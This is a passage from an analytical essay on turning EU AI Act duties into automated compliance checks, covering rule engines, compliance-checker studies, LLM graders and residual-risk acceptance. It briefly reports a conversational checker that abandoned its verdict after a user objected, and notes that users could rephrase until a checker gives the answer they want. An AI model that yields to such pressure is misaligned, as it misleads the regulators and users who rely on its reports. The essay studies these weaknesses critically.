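
Lawmakers could avoid some of this by writing more rules and fewer standards. *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives* (2020) quotes the usual example, in which a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule and a duty to drive at a "reasonable" speed is a standard. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow treated the choice as largely a question of when someone works out what the law requires. A rule takes more work to write because lawmakers have to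 settle its content beforehand, while a standard takes more work to apply because people have to work out what it requires each time. Rules are therefore more worthwhile for situations that occur often and resemble one another.

By this reasoning, lawmakers should write more rules for hiring software, which many companies sell for much the same purpose, than for frontier models. Only a few companies build frontier models, and each new generation may bring dangers that nobody has had to regulate before. The vagueness of Article 55 is then partly a sensible response to not knowing what those dangers will be, but it also makes the law hardest to encode for the models that could do the most harm.

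Some duties in AI law are not open-textured, and even open-textured ones have clear cases. A company that did no adversarial testing has not met the duty to evaluate its model, however "state of the art" is interpreted. Because a company must meet all its duties to comply, an engine's "fail" is also easier to justify than its "pass". One missed deadline can show a breach, if the facts are right and no exception applies, but an overall pass requires a correct answer on every duty, including those that depend on words like "appropriate".

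### What happens when people encode a simple law

The second premise, that encoding a law fixes an interpretation of it, holds even for laws much simpler than Article 55. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti showed this with speed limits in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a 2013 conference paper that later became a chapter of *Robot Law*. They asked 52 programmers to write software to detect speeding in the record of a real car journey and issue mock tickets.

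According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point who had two weeks to write their programs. Each worked independently with the same two data sets, the speeds recorded by the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and the speed limits along the route. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law", another to implement its intent, and a third to follow a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed.

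*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics, recounts that the number of tickets for the hour-long commute ranged from none at all to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The researchers later wrote that a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets in an hour, on a route that never had more than two police cars.

A short invented record shows how programs can differ so much without any of them making an arithmetical error. The car's speed is recorded once a second where the limit is 65 miles per hour:

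```
Speed:   64  66  67  66  64  66  68  64

One ticket per reading above the limit:             5
One ticket per unbroken stretch above the limit:    2
One ticket per journey with any speeding:           1
Tickets only above 70 miles per hour:               0
```

The wording of a speed limit doesn't tell a programmer which of these to choose. Lawmakers had little reason to settle the question when a police officer typically measured a car's speed once and stopped the driver once. With continuous data, the students had to decide what counts as a single offence and whether to tolerate small excesses. One reason to tolerate them, Practical Ethics points out, is that the car exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to it.

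The students had no legal training, and one journey can't show how often real enforcement software would go wrong. Each program would have issued the same tickets every time it ran, so the variation came from the people who wrote the programs rather than from inconsistent machines. The researchers suggested that a legislature or enforcement agency could reduce it by writing a precise specification and testing the software rigorously. Whoever writes the specification then decides whether the journey results in five tickets or none.

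Adding lawyers to the team doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024), fifteen teams tried to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that would tell members of the public how the law applied to them. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The tools mostly gave incorrect legal advice and made the law look stricter than it was, even when the team included a law student. The participants trusted their tools and didn't recognise the errors. They were students working on a short task, so a professional team with more time might do better. Still, the result gives companies a reason not to rely on engineers' confidence in the tools they build.

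Other projects have been more successful. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that Mlang, a system for running the French income tax rules as code, passed all 476 usable test cases that tax administration lawyers wrote for 2018. Catala, a programming language designed for legislation, matched the results of the official French simulator for family benefits. Both sets of laws consist largely of calculations, and both projects could check their results against official ones, but nobody has a similar set of correct answers for "appropriate" safety mitigations.

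Even benefits law contains hidden choices of interpretation. Researchers who encoded the French rules on housing benefits found these "micro-choices" through legal analysis and interviews. Comparing two programs' outputs had not revealed them, and such a comparison can't reveal a questionable interpretation that both programs share. *Grading Executable Legal Rules* also describes a study in which legally trained people encoded the Australian Copyright Act. Their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on the meaning of key terms. Agreeing on meanings makes the results consistent, but the coders could all have agreed on a meaning that a court would reject.

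Supporters of automation can fairly reply that human interpreters disagree too. Two lawyers may give a company opposite opinions on whether its safeguards are appropriate, and two judges may decide similar cases differently. If inconsistency disqualified an interpreter, it would disqualify people as well, and an engine would at least treat identical inputs identically. The stronger objection is that an encoded interpretation is harder to correct. When lawyers disagree, each can attack the other's reasons, and a court can eventually choose between them. When a company installs one encoded interpretation across all its products, it hides the disagreement without resolving it.

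A more ambitious reply is that software need not fix an interpretation in advance. The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett have predicted a new form of law, the micro-directive, in which a machine turns a general goal into a precise instruction for each situation. In an example quoted in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness*, a driver with twelve years of experience sees a limit of 51.2 miles per hour on her dashboard on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. The machine calculated that limit, which is not written in any statute, from the conditions and a goal such as balancing safety against travel time.

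This weakens the second premise, because no programmer needs to anticipate the rainy Tuesday. But somebody still has to decide how many minutes of travel time are worth a given increase in the risk of a crash, and the machine applies that decision to every driver. For an AI model, the equivalent decision would be how much systemic risk its benefits justify. A language model that judged each company's safeguards separately would have the same problem, and it might be impossible to tell what trade-off it had applied.

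An engine can also avoid fixing an interpretation by returning "escalate" whenever a case depends on an open-textured term. This is a sensible design, but it means that a person determines compliance in those cases.

### Why authority matters even if the engine is right

Even if an engine encoded the best available interpretation of "appropriate", its result would not bind the AI Office or the Court of Justice, but neither would the opinion of the company's lawyer. The third premise therefore shows only that an engine can't rule as a regulator or court does. It doesn't explain why a company should treat the engine's result differently from its own lawyer's conclusion.

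Pasquale (2019) argues in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* that accountability requires a responsible person to express the reasons for a legal judgement in language. He imagines a red-light camera that fines a motorist and takes the money from her bank account, with no possibility of appeal. No individual official's bias affects the fine. But in his view, responsibility has merely passed from officials to the people who wrote the software, and nobody has to explain the decision to the motorist. He extends the argument to corporate compliance, where he also sees a limit to automation.

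A company can ask its lawyer why she considers a safeguard, such as a filter, appropriate. She can reconsider if she learns that publishing the model's weights makes the filter useless, and the company can hold her to her answer. A rule engine can display the condition it applied, but it can't justify the choice of that condition. Someone at the company has to justify it, and if no one can, the company doesn't really have a legal conclusion.

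Pasquale accepts some automation. He thinks it makes sense for a chatbot to issue a fishing licence, and he supports software that helps lawyers instead of replacing them. His argument is less convincing for bright-line duties, where the reason is usually short and obvious, such as a report due on Tuesday arriving on Thursday. It is much stronger for open-textured duties, where the reasons are most of what an outsider needs to judge the conclusion.

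Legal philosophers disagree about whether hard cases have a correct answer for a rule engine to find. Chesterman compares three positions in *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*. Ronald Dworkin believed that even difficult legal questions have one right answer, but that a computer could not find it because interpreting the law requires political morality. Joseph Raz compared judges in such cases to subordinate legislators who must make new law. Hart held that judges must choose when existing law doesn't determine a decision.

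If Dworkin was right about the single answer but wrong about computers, a good enough engine could identify what the law requires before any court did. It could not bind anyone, but a company would have good reason to follow it. If Raz or Hart was right, the engine could at most predict the choice a court would make. An accurate prediction would be very useful to a company planning a release, but the regulator or court would still have to make the choice, and might have good reasons to depart from its past decisions.

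Chesterman also considers whether AI regulation deserves an exception. People may object to having their fate decided by statistics, but that objection doesn't apply to an AI system that fails an automated check, and regulators can rerun a system with slightly altered inputs to look for bias. He accepts that automated checks could make AI systems more transparent and easier to control, but concludes that politically legitimate and accountable actors must still draw the red lines and exercise ultimate oversight. That seems right for systemic risk, because the people a dangerous model might harm still have a claim to an explanation.

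A regulator could make automated results more authoritative by publishing its own engine. If the AI Office encoded its reading of "appropriate", passing that check would be much better evidence of compliance than passing a check by the company's own software, because it would reflect how the enforcer understood the law at the time. The Court of Justice could still reject that reading.

### When a legislature makes the algorithm the law

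A legislature can go further than a regulator and write the algorithm into the law. *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (Cuéllar and Huq, 2022) describes laws in which an algorithm defines the legal requirement. In one example, a money-laundering statute names a learning algorithm as part of an adequate detection system, and a bank that incorporates the algorithm is safe from liability. In another, an algorithm sets pollution limits for factories and adjusts them as companies change their behaviour.

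The third premise does not hold for such laws. If a statute sets a factory's limit at whatever the official program calculates, the program's output is the limit, and a court has no more accurate interpretation to find. An engine that correctly compares the factory's emissions with that limit determines whether the factory complies.

EU law already uses software in a similar way for lorries. Manufacturers must calculate the official carbon dioxide emissions of most new heavy lorries by entering data on components such as the engine and tyres into VECTO, a simulation program supplied by the European Commission. A lorry may emit more or less on a particular road, but the law uses the simulated figure.

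An algorithm can change a rule while appearing only to enforce it. *Inside Baseball* (2026) studies the automated system that calls balls and strikes in Major League Baseball, and finds a deliberate gap between a clear rule and its technological enforcement. The rulebook defines the strike zone as a space over home plate whose height depends on points on the batter's body. The automated system uses a flat rectangle instead, with its top and bottom set as percentages of the batter's height. Once the league treats the system's call as final, the rectangle determines whether a pitch is a strike, even if the older definition would give a different result.

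When the legal standard is an algorithm, people argue about its inputs instead of its interpretation. A factory owner might say that a sensor was faulty. A regulator might say that a bank had not really "incorporated" the required algorithm because it left out half of its transactions. A court may then have to decide what "incorporated" means, so some interpretation can remain.

People can also dispute the algorithm's legitimacy. Cuéllar and Huq emphasise that such a system moves human judgement to an earlier stage, where designers choose the goals, the data and the trade-offs. These designers may know little about the people their choices affect, and the public may not realise that the designers made any choices. Legislators must also trust the technologists who build the algorithm, which gives industry a chance to influence the design. A system that keeps adapting could let an old political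 majority control policy long after voters have replaced it.

On the other hand, a legislature that has to write its goal into an algorithm must state it precisely. Cuéllar and Huq count this as an advantage, because the public can then see and debate the trade-offs if the legislature discloses them. Legislators who all support "appropriate" safeguards might find that they disagree sharply once they have to decide what probability of a catastrophic cyberattack to allow.

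A future AI law could adopt this approach by treating a model's safeguards as legally sufficient if they block 99% of the attacks in an official test, which an accredited laboratory runs on a specified version of the model. A rule engine could then determine whether a model met that requirement, as long as the laboratory's figures were sound. But a company could train its safeguards on attacks resembling the official ones and pass the test, while its model remained vulnerable to a new kind of attack. The company would still have complied with the law, even though the legislature had chosen a poor test.

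Article 55 contains no such provision. The closest provision in the Act is the compute threshold, which creates only a presumption. Whether a company has adequately evaluated its model and mitigated the risks depends on open-textured terms that no official program defines. If the company's engine returns "pass" on these duties, the company should record which interpretation the engine applied and who chose it, so that a lawyer or the AI Office can challenge it.

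## How well automated compliance checkers perform

A pass from a compliance checker is only evidence of compliance, so a company that relies on it needs to know what the checker examined and how often the checker is wrong. The first is much easier to find out than the second.

### What the tools cover

Tao and colleagues found 45 checkers for the EU AI Act through Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's store of custom chatbots. They kept twelve that were publicly available and fairly popular, that assessed a system instead of just advertising a service, and that followed the final text of the Act. They then recorded which of 18 articles each tool covered.

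| Part of the AI Act | Checkers that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) and high-risk classification (Article 6) | 10 each |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) and classification of models with systemic risk (Article 51) | 9 each |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers (Article 53) | 7 |
| Additional duties for models with systemic risk (Article 55) | 6 |
| Lifecycle duties for high-risk systems (Articles 9 to 15) | 4 or 5 each |
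| Fundamental-rights impact assessment (Article 27) and registration (Article 49) | 3 each |

Most tools only classify systems. A user can say in one click that a product ranks job applicants, but someone has to examine data sets, logs and test results to find out whether the training data were suitable or whether recruiters can really overrule the ranking. None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covered Articles 9 to 15. The two conversational assistants covered all of those articles, but their answers could depend on how the user phrased the question. The two tools that analyse documents or model outputs covered most of the articles but didn't classify systems.

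A small company could therefore learn from a questionnaire that its hiring software is high-risk, but get no help in finding out whether the software meets the requirements for high-risk systems. This is reasonable for a tool that offers only a classification, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge, though filing the result as proof of compliance is harder to justify.

Even the figures in the table overstate how well the tools perform, because a tool can cover an article and still apply it wrongly. The researchers did not establish a definitive correct answer for each case, since the answer can depend on detailed facts and exceptions. Their study identifies gaps and contradictions in the tools, but without those answers it can't provide an error rate.

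They also tested what users receive by running six invented cases through the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. The cases were an emotion-recognition system for the workplace, CV-screening software, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter and a model used only for research. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely", with averages for individual tools ranging from 34% to 92%.

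Some hedging is appropriate, because a checker often lacks a fact that would settle the question. But the reports hedged more on the spam filter, an easy case, than on the CV-screening software, a harder one, with average rates of 73% and 49%. The European Commission's own checker had one of the highest rates, at 83%, even though Tao and colleagues rated it among the three strongest tools overall. A count of cautious words is therefore a poor measure of quality. The researchers recommend that reports give a conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how that fact would change the conclusion, which would be more useful to users.

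Another gap, which matters more for the user's next step, is that only four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that established the user's legal role. The company that develops a high-risk system and the company that uses it have different duties, so a report that omits the role can give the correct risk level but list the wrong duties.

### Wrong answers from wrong or missing facts

None of the twelve tools explicitly checked whether the user's answers were complete and consistent. One questionnaire listed "real-time biometric identification" among the prohibited practices and classed any system as prohibited if the user selected it. The ban covers only remote identification in public places for law enforcement, so a company with a lawful private use had to select "none of the practices mentioned" to continue. Another questionnaire avoided the problem by including these limits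 in the question.

A conversational checker lets users explain such details, but it also lets them argue with its verdict. The assistant that dropped its "prohibited" verdict after an objection was correcting a mistake, but one conversation can't show whether it would have resisted a user who was wrong or who simply wanted a lighter classification. Tao and colleagues warn that people could keep rephrasing their descriptions until they get the answer they want.

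In *ContextLens*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make a checker record what it could not determine. A language model reads a description of a case and answers narrow questions about individual legal provisions, with "not sure" and "none of the above" among the possible answers. Fixed rules then combine the answers to classify the case as permitted, prohibited or not applicable. For the AI Act, the researchers took their questions from one of the questionnaires that Tao and colleagues tested, so in effect a language model filled in the form instead of a person.

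On 600 synthetic cases under the AI Act, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, got 71% right when it chose the result directly and 88% right with the hybrid method. The best result was 89%, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, or about 65 wrong answers. On 628 cases under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the hybrid method made several models less accurate, with Gemini 2.5 Flash falling from 92% to 83%.

The researchers also counted the facts missing from each description. Depending on the model, between 98% and 100% of the cases lacked at least one fact, and the AI Act cases lacked more than five on average. This count is probably too high, because it includes every "none of the above" answer as a missing fact. For a spam filter, "none of the above" can be the correct answer to a question about high-risk uses. Still, a description of a few lines will usually leave out something that matters.

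In one of the GDPR cases, for example, Microsoft had updated its privacy policy and informed users by email and on its website, without reducing their rights. The data set's correct answer was "permitted". The GDPR allows a company to process personal data only if it has at least one lawful basis, such as consent or a contract. Gemini 2.5 Flash found no evidence of consent and answered "not sure" about a contract. It could not confirm any other basis either, so the rules returned "prohibited".

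This counted as an error, although Li and colleagues thought the update might plausibly have been unlawful. The description doesn't justify either answer. If Microsoft's contract with its users made the processing necessary, the company had a lawful basis; otherwise it needed another one. The model correctly identified this uncertainty, but the fixed rules then discarded it, when a more useful rule would have triggered a request for the contract.

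### Language models against legal experts

Researchers need correct answers to measure errors, and for open-textured duties the nearest substitute is the opinion of people with legal training. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) compared ten language models with such people to see whether models could take over compliance assessment, which is slow and expensive. By some estimates the paper cites, assessing one AI system can take up to two and a half days and cost 7,500 euros.

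Companies rarely publish the documents such an assessment relies on, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of technical documentation, 15 for each of eight high-risk uses, including credit scoring and exam proctoring. Each excerpt described how an invented system addressed one article of the Act, such as the article on risk management or the one on human oversight. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

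Six annotators, all law students, law graduates or qualified lawyers, then rated the excerpts. Three of them scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). The models received the same documents and similar instructions, but only the annotators could look things up elsewhere.

Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely with the experts. Its score was within one point of their median in 113 of the 120 cases, and its agreement was 0.863 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest agreement, at 0.624. It scored compliance higher than the median expert in 54% of the excerpts and lower in less than 2%. GPT-4o also scored compliance too high. Telling it to be harsh and critical reduced this bias but worsened its agreement with the experts on the other measures.

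The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. A company that screened its documents with o3-mini would approve many that experts doubted. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave slightly lower scores than the experts on average, so it would more often send acceptable documents to a lawyer for review. That wastes some of the lawyer's time but is much less likely to let a breach go unnoticed.

The experts also disagreed with one another. On a similar scale, their agreement was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate. The best model's higher figure of 0.863 does not show that it is more reliable than a lawyer, because it compares the model with the median of three experts, which removes much of their individual variation. The experts' figure compares them with each other. Much of their disagreement came from two annotators whose scores leaned in opposite directions, and without those two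 the figure rises to 0.786.

Using the median can also hide disagreement. The three experts disagreed most over an excerpt on risk management for credit scoring, which they scored 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that answered 5 counted as exactly right, even though one legally trained expert thought the system very probably broke the law. A company would want to know that expert's reasons before relying on the score.

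The test covers a small part of a real assessment. Each excerpt concerned a single article for a high-risk system, and none covered the duties of general-purpose model providers. A language model wrote the breaches, which may make them easier for other language models to find, although the annotators judged the excerpts plausible. The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Even perfect agreement would only show that a model can read a document as an expert does, without establishing that the AI system behaves as the document describes.

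### Testing the running system

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes checks on the system as well as its documents. It translates Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and some related duties into 43 criteria that software can test. Some tests run before each new version goes live, and others continue while people use the system. Every result is stored with the article it relates to, so an auditor can search the record by article number.

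In one case study, a regulated advisory service's chatbot searches 84,000 documents before it answers. The company rebuilt the document collection every week but didn't change the model itself, so nobody reassessed the risks. Over six weeks and three rebuilds, the share of answers containing made-up information rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions.

The framework deals with this through a trigger that compares the document collection's current digital fingerprint with the one stored at the last assessment. If they differ, the check fails until somebody reassesses the system. Even correcting a comma changes the fingerprint, so a failed check doesn't necessarily mean the change is dangerous. Other triggers respond to edited prompts, further fine-tuning, shifts in the chatbot's answers and newly discovered abilities. The mildest signals start automated tests within four hours,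 more serious ones also require a manual review within 48 hours, and a new ability leads to a full reassessment.

### Turning "appropriate" into a number

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have "appropriate levels" of robustness. Paul and Nandy turn this into a pass mark with a short formula:

```
pass mark = max(floor, baseline − tolerated loss)
```

The baseline is the level of robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation. The tolerated loss is how far the system may fall below that claim. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard.

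In the case study, 8% of the attacks designed to get prohibited advice out of the chatbot succeeded, so it resisted 92%. With invented values for the other numbers, the formula can give either result:

```
                     Provider A    Provider B
Floor                   90%           90%
Baseline claimed        97%           92%
Tolerated loss           3 points      3 points
Pass mark               94%           90%
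Attacks resisted        92%           92%
Result                  fail          pass
```

Provider A must reach 94%, three points below its claim. Three points below Provider B's claim is only 89%, so the 90% floor applies instead. The two chatbots are equally robust, but only Provider B's passes, because Provider B claimed less. The formula holds a company to its own claims, but it also gives the company a reason to claim less. The floor limits how much a company can gain by doing this, so the choice of floor is the most important decision in the calculation.

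The framework also checks that the pass mark is not below the floor. When applied correctly, the formula never gives a lower one, so this check only catches a pass mark that somebody has entered by hand.

Paul and Nandy want companies to record each number with its source, so that an assessor can dispute it. They don't claim to have discovered what "appropriate" means. Recording the numbers this way partly answers the objection that encoding a legal term hides the disagreement about its meaning. A regulator who thought 90% too low for credit advice could see the figure and reject it without reading any code.

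The software tests for bias in a similar way, sending the chatbot the same request many times while varying the user's implied age, income, region or gender. It compares eight measurable features of the answers, such as how strongly they recommend something and how difficult they are to read. The chatbot passes if none of these features shows a statistically significant difference. The advisory chatbot failed on three of the eight after 500 queries. It might have passed with 20 queries, because the same differences might not have reached significance. A company that uses this rule should therefore fix the number of queries in advance.

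The choice of test matters as much as the pass mark. In the other case study, of a system that writes marketing copy, the safety filter blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful outputs but let through 34% of claims that were technically true but misleading. The filter would have had an excellent result under a rule that tested only for overt harm.

### Eight problems out of eight

*Governance-as-Code* compares its framework with a manual audit of the advisory chatbot. A team of lawyers and engineers spent 72 hours on the audit and found eight problems. The framework found the same eight in 18 hours. People spent 14 of those hours reviewing the failures it flagged, so collecting the evidence took about four.

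This is an impressive saving, but eight problems are too few to show that the software rarely misses one. Suppose that it detects each problem independently with probability p. It then finds all eight with probability p^8. If p were 69%, this would still happen about 5% of the time:

```
0.69^8 ≈ 0.05
```

By the usual statistical convention, the result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 69%. A framework that missed three problems in ten would still have some chance of finding every problem in a sample this small. The framework also found all four problems in the marketing system, but including them raises the lower limit only to about 78%.

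A problem that the software missed would also be hard to notice later. The human reviewers in the case study examined flagged failures, which would not have included it. Even someone who found other evidence of the problem might defer to the software's pass result, because people tend to trust a machine's output.

The comparison can't reveal problems that both the software and the manual audit missed. It also doesn't show that a court would call all eight problems found breaches of the Act. Paul and Nandy say they measured failures against their own reading of the Act. They also say broader tests are needed because they studied only two systems.

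Their framework assumes that somebody has already decided a system's risk class, which they regard as a legal judgement. That decision affects which reported problems count as legal breaches. The marketing system was limited-risk, with mainly transparency duties, yet three of its four reported problems came under Articles 10, 11 and 15, which set requirements for high-risk systems. The company may have had good reasons to fix all four, but only the fourth, a missing machine-readable label on generated content, was clearly a breach of the rules for its class. A lawyer would have to separate the legal breaches from the advice.

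One of the eight findings on the chatbot also depends on an easily overlooked interpretation. The company sent out 12,000 answers a day and had people check 50 of them, or 0.4%. The framework calculated that 50 was far fewer than they needed to check to "detect a 5% quality deviation at 95% confidence".

Whether it was depends on what "detect" means. If 5% of the answers are faulty, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains at least one faulty answer is

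```
1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%
```

On this reading, the company was only nine answers short of the 59 it would need to reach the 95% target. After two days at the old rate, the chance would be above 99%.

But the company can't tell from one bad answer whether 5% or 15% of its answers are bad. If "detect" means estimating the fault rate to within five percentage points, the usual cautious calculation requires about 385 answers, so 50 is far too few. Both readings of "detect" are sensible, but they lead to opposite views of the same oversight programme. The law requires effective human oversight but doesn't specify which calculation to use. Neither calculation would help customers who had already acted on a bad answer, because the company checked its sample after sending the answers out.

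### Automated compliance and the timing of laws

Today's tools will improve, and some lawyers think this should affect how governments regulate AI. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O’Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that future AI systems will be able to do much of the work that regulation demands, which they call automated compliance. These systems could test other models for dangerous abilities, watch for incidents, write transparency reports, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators. O’Keefe and Frazier generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that cheaper compliance would ease the trade-off between safety and innovation.

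If a law takes effect before tools to automate compliance exist, companies must do the work by hand, and this is hardest for small companies. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose an "automatability trigger", a clause under which a law takes effect only once software can largely automate compliance with it.

Their example is an imaginary law against exporting the weights of certain AI models without authorisation. It would cover models that cost more than 10 million dollars in computing to train and that make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. At present, experts test for this ability largely by hand. The law would come into force one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test could identify these models. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. It would also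 have to cost no more than 10,000 dollars per model, be available to every company on fair terms and produce a summary that people could review. All these figures are illustrative.

The 1% limit on missed models is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the Secretary would need to see it catch 299 of them without a miss. If it caught all of only eight, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 31% at the same confidence level. Officials would struggle to find 299 models that could help an amateur build a pathogen. They could test many variants of a few models, but variants provide less evidence than independent examples. The draft leaves the decision to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion", so in practice an official would have to judge whether weaker evidence was enough.

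O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous abilities may arrive before the tools that detect them, in which case the law would take effect too late. They also expect that how much a tool saves will be hard to define and measure. But they think a trigger would encourage developers to build compliance tools, because they could expect a market for them. That is plausible for independent vendors. A company that the law would restrict has an incentive not to build a tool, since the restriction doesn't begin until the tool exists, and such companies may be best able to build it.

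Another proposal is to treat the use of approved tools as evidence of compliance. A company that used one properly might face fewer inspections or receive a rebuttable presumption that it had complied. A stronger version would treat proper use as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block lawsuits for negligence. Companies that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information would not receive this protection. The tools would also need to resist manipulation, and regulators would need confidence that the tools achieve the intended safety results in real use.

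The public checkers that Tao and colleagues examined are far from meeting these conditions. A tool that doesn't check its inputs for contradictions can't show whether a company has described its system honestly. The criteria in *Governance-as-Code* come closer, because the software tests the system directly and leaves a record. But a regulator would first have to approve the pass marks, the attacks used in the tests and the meaning of words like "detect".

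### Which costs would remain

The law professor Paul Ohm makes a stronger prediction in his essay *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025). As O'Keefe and Frazier quote him, automation will push the cost of compliance "so close to zero" that policymakers should consider assuming that most regulations impose no compliance burden. Ohm accepts that some of the work will be hard to automate, but O'Keefe and Frazier expect these remaining costs to be larger than he does. They also point out that costs have not reached zero yet, so his prediction offers little guidance on what to regulate in the meantime.

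Some of the costs they expect to remain come from tasks that software can't do. AI agents that work on computers can't physically guard a data centre, and some safety tests need people to attack a model themselves, because the purpose is to find out what people would try. Other costs come from rules that require time to pass. If a law obliged developers to wait six months before distributing the weights of their most advanced models, an AI system could speed up the paperwork but not shorten the wait.

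The audit of the advisory chatbot gives a rough idea of how much time automation might save. If software collected all the evidence without any staff time, the 14 hours of human review would remain, which is 19% of the original 72. To cut the time much further, the company would also have to automate the review, in which people decide what a failed check means.

Regulation also has costs beyond compliance work. A company may have to redesign a product to meet a safety standard, or spend money on safeguards instead of research. It may decide that a product is no longer worth selling. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper which found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to disappear. Automation could have saved some of those apps if paperwork made them unprofitable, but not those that depended on using data in ways the law no longer allowed.

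## What it means to accept residual systemic risk

Even if automation made compliance almost free, a company with a finished model would still have to decide whether to release it. Most people the remaining risk could affect have no say in that decision.

### What counts as acceptance

A person or board accepts a residual risk when they know roughly what it is, could refuse it, decide to go ahead anyway, and are accountable for that decision.

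An analyst might calculate that a model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an attack costing a billion euros, which is an expected loss of a million euros a year. This is only an estimate of the risk. It isn't enough to decide whether the model is worth that risk, and the analyst usually has no power to stop the release.

A company that never tests whether its model could help attackers break into hospital networks tolerates a risk unknowingly, because nobody there has considered the danger to the hospitals and decided to go ahead. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use "accept" more loosely. They write that companies necessarily accept some risk when they deploy a system, for example a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. This usage rightly denies companies an excuse for not looking, but it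 doesn't distinguish a company that weighed the risk from one that never asked about it.

Accepting a risk also differs from complying with the law, since an executive may knowingly accept a risk that the law forbids her company to impose. For some AI systems, though, complying with the law includes judging whether the risk is acceptable.

### Article 9 and Article 55

The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out how providers of high-risk systems must manage risk. Their measures must leave a residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, that "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't say who judges this, but the provider has to meet the requirement and so makes the first judgement. A national authority may later disagree.

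The article also requires a provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it can't eliminate, and give the system's users information and, where appropriate, training. According to VDE, a German technical association, the standard EN 18228 ranks these measures, with safe design first and user information last. If the overall residual risk is still unacceptable, the provider may not sell the system. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

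Article 9 combines this judgement with checks that a rule engine can run, because providers must test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. Suppose a provider decides that its hiring software's rate of wrongly rejecting qualified applicants may be up to three percentage points higher for women than for men. The measured difference is two points, so the rule engine returns a pass. If 50,000 qualified women apply, the software will still wrongly reject about 1,000 more of them than it would at the men's rate. Even after a pass, the provider has to judge whether that is acceptable.

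Article 55, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers of general-purpose models to mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify how much risk may remain. The Act expressly requires providers to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable when their software ranks job applicants, but not when their model might help someone build a biological weapon.

A provider can nearly always reduce risk a little more by making its model less useful, so it needs a reason to stop at some point. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links the Act's idea of acceptable residual risk to precaution, to proportionality and to the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This approach could also help with Article 55, but the provider would still have to decide what is reasonable. The Code of Practice gives companies that sign it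 a procedure for making that decision.

### The Code's procedure, step by step

Commitment 4 of the Safety and Security chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* starts with risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability. A company might place a model in a low tier for cyber offence if the model can explain known software flaws, and in a higher one if it can find and exploit new flaws in a well-defended network. The tiers must be measurable, and the company may add other metrics, such as risk estimates or the model's tendencies.

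At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached, so a company always has to plan for a more dangerous model than the one it is releasing. It must outline the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The Code requires tiers for the four risks it always covers, but a company may use different criteria for other systemic risks if tiers don't suit them.

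A tier describes what a model can do, so the company also needs an acceptance criterion that connects the tier to a decision. For example, it might accept a second-tier model only if it filters the model's answers and verifies users' identities. The company must then justify why applying this criterion keeps the risk acceptable.

This justification is harder than it looks because, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible. They often leave out what affects its likelihood, such as who might attack and how well the targets can defend themselves. A model's hacking score could stay the same for a year while the danger doubled because more criminals had learned to use it.

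The company applies its criteria with a safety margin. The margin must suit the risk and allow for the possibility that the model will improve after the tests, that the tests understated its abilities, and that people will get around the safeguards or switch them off. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave such margins out.

Next, the company determines whether each systemic risk is acceptable and whether the overall risk is. The overall judgement matters because individually small risks add up. Suppose a board would accept a 1% chance per year of a catastrophe from each of the Code's four risks. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

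```
1 − 0.99^4 ≈ 3.9%
```

A board that regards 1% as its limit for the model as a whole would be accepting almost four times as much.

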